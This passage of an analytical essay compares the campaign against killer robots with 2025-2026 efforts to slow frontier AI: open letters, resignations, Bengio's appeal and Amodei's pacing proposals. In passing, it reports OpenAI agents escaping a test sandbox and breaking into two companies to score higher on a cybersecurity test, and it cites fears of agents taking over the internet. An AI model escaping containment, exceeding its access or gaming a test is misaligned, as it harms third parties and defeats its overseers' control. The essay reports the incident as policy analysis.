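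Someone can support red lines and still build frontier models, which helps explain why people like Pachocki signed. The organisers had held workshops and spoken to diplomats from more than twenty countries, but by early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not announced an agreement on red lines or started negotiating one.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. They had reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its model training in response.

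A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

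The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). Signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a count of signatures from the first day alongside staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
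| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the staff numbers include people in sales and other departments. Mowshowitz also found xAI conspicuously absent. In a copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first evening, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though two of the signatories' employers had endorsed the request.

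Unlike the 2018 petition against Project Maven, this letter had endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of the bosses signed it too. It is therefore better evidence of what experts fear, but it exerts weaker pressure because no company had to give anything up.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter's wording was far too soft. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought many signatories would have rejected a stronger version.

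Some American state lawmakers went further than the employees and urged the companies to coordinate their pace, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), came from the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety.

### Resignations and Bengio's appeal

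Several people have decided that working inside the companies is no longer defensible. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. On 9 September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned because AI might cause human extinction. Researchers had left with such warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important employees who stayed publicly supported the warning. Public attention to AI risk then rose sharply, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott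 and Hendrycks, 2026).

Bengio had worked on the deep-learning methods behind today's models and had signed the 2023 letter. In October he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) rejected two common reasons for staying in the race, that China must not win it and that only one's own company can be trusted to deploy the technology morally. He argued that neither China nor the United States, nor any of the companies, was ready to build the technology safely. He also did not expect adequate regulation in time, although the companies were asking for it.

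Of the appeals described here, Bengio's comes closest to an attempt at stigma, because he wants people to believe that someone who puts safety first should not work at a frontier company. Yet he wrote that he was not judging those who stay, and admitted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. He was also hiring for his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work that month.

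As with the weapons pledge, departures will slow a company only if it can't replace the people who leave. Coxon described an obstacle to such protests when he told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that his colleagues felt something close to "resignation" about the race and thought the most they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei asks companies to slow down without stopping. In September 2026 he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves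 itself, and broader pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will do a great deal of good, and that people can build it safely.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a trial version with a 14-day wait. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei called that delay substantial because leading American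 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic still competes to build the strongest models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but complains that a company racing towards superintelligence to set a good example also makes its rivals race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The main demands are easier to compare in a table.

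| Effort | Kind of demand | Could the companies keep building stronger models? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop for at least six months | Not during the pause |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Stop until two conditions are met | Yes, short of superintelligence |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Regulate by forbidding particular uses and behaviours | Yes, within the limits |
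| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Prepare the means to slow down | Yes |
| Bengio's appeal, October 2026 | Leave the companies | Only with other staff |
| Amodei's proposals, September and November 2026 | Slow down and regulate | Yes, at a limited speed |

The demands with the most support inside the companies do the least to stigmatize the technology, and the declarations on responsible military AI have the same drawback.

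Of the five signs of stigma, the language has spread quickly. Altman, who leads one of the fastest developers, said on a podcast in July that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development". According to Bengio, Altman and Amodei both told the UN Security Council that autumn that the world needed to slow down. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause in training were small sacrifices, though both companies also had practical security reasons. Companies build frontier AI openly and advertise each new model. Anthropic listed its shares less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, and a listing would have been much harder for a company in a stigmatized industry.

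### Frontier AI as a source of prestige

Governments compete to have frontier AI in their countries. In South Korea, which resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, the science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to develop "sovereign" AI models with public support. India had chosen the start-up Sarvam for a similar project that April. In November 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. The news agency Xinhua reported that she linked the centres to a wider goal of technological sovereignty (*EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, 2026).

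Besides prestige, a government may spend on its own model for the sake of its economy, language or security, or because a foreign supplier could cut it off. A name is free and adds no computing power, so the choice of name is better evidence of a concern for status. On 29 September 2026, an American executive order directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Less than a year earlier, campaigners had asked governments to prohibit superintelligence.

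The American usage also blurs the category the campaigners were trying to create. If an official form calls a tax agency's chatbot "Super Intelligence", a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban chatbots. No government calls its air defences "killer robots", so the Campaign never faced this problem.

A government that is proud of its AI companies can still inspect them, as governments do with banks and airlines, but it will find it hard to treat their main product as disgraceful. Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers had mixed reactions to Amodei's September essay.

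### Frontier AI and autonomous weapons, feature by feature

| Feature | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | Is a norm easier to build for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable threshold | No, the same weapon may or may not be autonomous | Partly, since people can measure the computing used in training | Somewhat easier |
| Visible victims | Deaths are hard to attribute to autonomy | None from the feared catastrophe | No easier |
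| Value to the holder | High for armies | High for armies, companies and most of the economy | Harder |
| Number of developers | Many countries and small firms | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier |
| Detectability | Poor, because software decides | Better, because training needs many chips and large data centres | Easier |
| Everyday users | None | More than a billion people | Harder |
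| Dissent by insiders | Mostly from engineers outside the arms industry | From staff and chief executives of leading developers | Easier |
| Danger to the builder | Limited to accidents and escalation | Possibly loss of control over the system itself | Easier, if builders believe in the danger |

The threshold is less clear than the table may suggest. The 2023 signatories set it at GPT-4, which every leading company has long since passed. A limit on training computation is more precise. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But engineers keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem, because an evaluator inside the company could check when staff began using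 a new model for research. Somebody would still have to decide which models are strong enough for the rule to apply.

Inspectors can count chips and data centres, but they have no equivalent to count for drones. Even so, a count does not show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) left open what hardware checks for AI arms control would look like and whether they were feasible, and suggested looking for a bottleneck in manufacturing. Advanced chips have such a bottleneck because very few factories can make them. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no inspector can recall them. In July 2026 the employees' letter had to compete with another open letter, described by Willison, that defended the open sharing of models as part of a long tradition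 in software.

AI is difficult to stigmatize because many people use it every day, a problem no campaign against a weapon has had to face. People who use AI to write code or understand a medical letter will not easily see its makers as they would see a maker of nerve gas. But they may distinguish the model they already have from a much stronger one they never asked for. The survey experiments on military AI give campaigners some reason for hope, since respondents objected morally to particular uses rather than to the whole technology.

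The most important difference may be that frontier AI can endanger its own developer. Armies' fear for their own soldiers may have helped bring about the laser ban, and harm from frontier AI could begin inside the developer's computers, as it did at OpenAI in July.

The earlier payoffs for two states deciding whether to build autonomous weapons can show how much this might matter. A state got 6 if it alone built, 4 if neither did, 1 if both did and −4 if only its rival did. Suppose that each builder also runs a risk *q* of causing a disaster that takes 100 from each state's payoff. A state's choice doesn't change the risk from its rival, so we can leave that risk out when comparing building with not building. We can also ignore the small chance that both cause a disaster.

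| | Value of refraining | Value of building | Building is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival refrains | 4 | 6 − 100*q* | *q* is below 2% |
| Rival builds | −4 | 1 − 100*q* | *q* is below 5% |

A 5 percent risk of disaster therefore has the same effect as a stigma penalty of 5. Nobody has to impose the risk, and it affects Russia or China as much as the United States. With these invented numbers, even the lower of Soares's two ranges (2 to 20 percent) would make mutual restraint possible.

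But *q* is each builder's estimate of its own risk. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". A builder that puts its own risk at 1 percent will build, even if it puts its rival's at 20 percent, and its rival may believe the reverse. Bengio describes this attitude among the American companies. So the danger can replace stigma as a deterrent only if builders accept roughly the same estimate of the risk, including the risk from their own work.

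### Reasons to expect failure

A norm against frontier AI development would arguably be harder to establish than one against killer robots, which campaigners have not achieved. Frontier AI is worth much more to its owners, who include the same military powers. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the success of arms control partly by how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. Frontier AI has great military value, and most people feel no horror at it. In its summary of the article, CNAS, a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine.

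The arguments for continuing development are also the same. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* records that several great powers defended autonomous weapons by saying that others would build them anyway. Amodei uses the same logic when he refuses to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, although he also proposes restraint. Individual refusals have not stopped the work in either field because other companies and engineers were willing to do it.

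Demands have softened in both cases. The Campaign went from seeking a complete ban to seeking a mixture of prohibitions and rules. The most prominent requests about frontier AI were for a pause in 2023, and in 2026 they were for preparations for a possible slowdown. The softer demands attracted more powerful supporters and required less of them.

Delay also favours AI developers. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, describes the military talks as the first efforts at global AI regulation and their progress as "halting, at best". Governments took more than twelve years to agree on a description of an autonomous weapon. Amodei worried in September that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

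### Reasons to distrust the comparison

One argument against relying on the weapons record is that fewer parties would have to agree to limit frontier AI. A ban on autonomous weapons needs many governments because many can build or buy them, while frontier AI depends on a few companies in a few countries. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. American law could slow several of the leading developers without a treaty or a conference that works by consensus. Amodei has also asked his government to slow down the whole AI industry, and weapons manufacturers have rarely made such a request about their own.

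In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas compares military AI with nuclear weapons rather than landmines and draws three lessons from the nuclear record.

He argues that norms built into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon or even counter it. This is a more modest goal than abolition, and it would suit people who want more time. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them.

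He also finds that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. AI has such a community, and Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* treats the Campaign's launch in 2013 as a key moment in its formation. The Campaign may therefore have helped later efforts even though it has not secured a treaty. But the experts on frontier AI also profit from building it, which gives them knowledge and access that the Campaign lacked, and a reason to prefer rules they find acceptable.

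Maas's remaining lesson concerns "normal accidents", failures that people should expect in complicated, tightly connected systems because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. He concludes that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate for many military uses of AI. If that also applies to frontier models, builders have more to fear than they think, which should make restraint more attractive. It also counts against Amodei's belief that careful development can make the risk very small. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of the locked test environment that was meant to contain them.

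Maas was writing about military AI, seven years before the employees' letter, and he acknowledges important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The nuclear record is also only partly encouraging. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. Secure stockpiles and a taboo against use came later. For frontier AI, protections that arrive after development might be too late, because the feared accident could happen during training or testing, before anyone decides to use the system.

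An accident could also change opinion quickly, as the fallout from the 1954 hydrogen bomb test did. The OpenAI incident, a week before the employees' letter, hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but most of the appeals that followed mentioned it. A worse incident might build support for limits that governments now reject. It might also persuade some governments that they need stronger AI of their own for defence.

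Together, the differences make a slowdown by a few governments more likely than the weapons record suggests. They raise the chance of a general stigma much less, because frontier AI is valuable and has many users.

### How much one unfinished case can tell us

The campaign against killer robots shows that wide public disapproval and the support of a large majority of governments are not always enough to win over the great powers within thirteen years. It can also show how a campaign stalls, for example when one supplier replaces another. Researchers can look for such mechanisms in other fields, where they may also operate. But one case is weak evidence of how often such campaigns succeed.

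An example with invented numbers shows how little one failed campaign should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster considers two success rates equally likely for campaigns against valuable technologies, 50 percent and 10 percent. The forecaster then gives the next campaign a 30 percent chance of success, the average of the two. A definite failure is more likely if the true rate is 10 percent, so seeing one raises the probability of that rate from 50 to 64 percent and lowers the next campaign's chance of success to 24 percent.

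The campaign against killer robots has not definitely failed, since governments will keep talking until 2028. If two in five successful campaigns take longer than thirteen years, its lack of success so far lowers the forecast for a norm against frontier AI development only from 30 to about 27 percent. This assumes that the two campaigns belong to the same group, so a forecaster who thinks frontier AI is a different kind of problem should lower the forecast less.

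The two cases are also connected. The Future of Life Institute worked on both, some signatories are the same, and armies will use frontier models to make weapons more autonomous. A 2028 treaty on autonomous weapons would be encouraging in itself and would also give campaigners against frontier AI experienced diplomats and an established legal phrase to build on.

### Landmines or human cloning as the comparison

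Supporters of limits on frontier AI usually choose more encouraging precedents. The organisers of the red lines call cite the landmine treaty as proof that smaller countries and civil society can make binding law even when the largest military powers refuse to join. That comparison makes an AI treaty look achievable within a few years, perhaps through a group of willing governments working outside the UN's consensus rules.

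But many countries that joined the landmine ban had mines to destroy, whereas few of those likely to lead a treaty on frontier AI have a frontier developer to restrain. They could put some pressure on developers by denying them customers, data centres or staff, but development would continue elsewhere. The landmine case thus suggests that a treaty is more likely, but not that it would be very effective. The kind of fear that recently led some countries to leave the ban also already drives the AI race.

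The history of human cloning supports a different forecast. The 2023 pause letter named cloning among technologies that society had already stopped, and the organisers of the red lines call cite the UN's 2005 declaration against it. That declaration is not binding. Governments adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, after failing to agree on a treaty. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a person, and national laws and the disapproval of other scientists seem to have been enough to prevent it. In the related field of gene editing, scientists around the world condemned the Chinese researcher He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

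Hardly anyone had a strong reason to resist the norm against human cloning, because a cloned child gives a country no advantage over its rivals and earns a company very little. If frontier AI were similar, campaigners could worry less about the CCW and more about what researchers think of one another, as Bengio does. Gain-of-function research, another example in the pause letter, had more practical value. It includes experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and some scientists consider them useful for preparing for pandemics. The American government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, over the objections of researchers who wanted to continue, and lifted the pause three years later.
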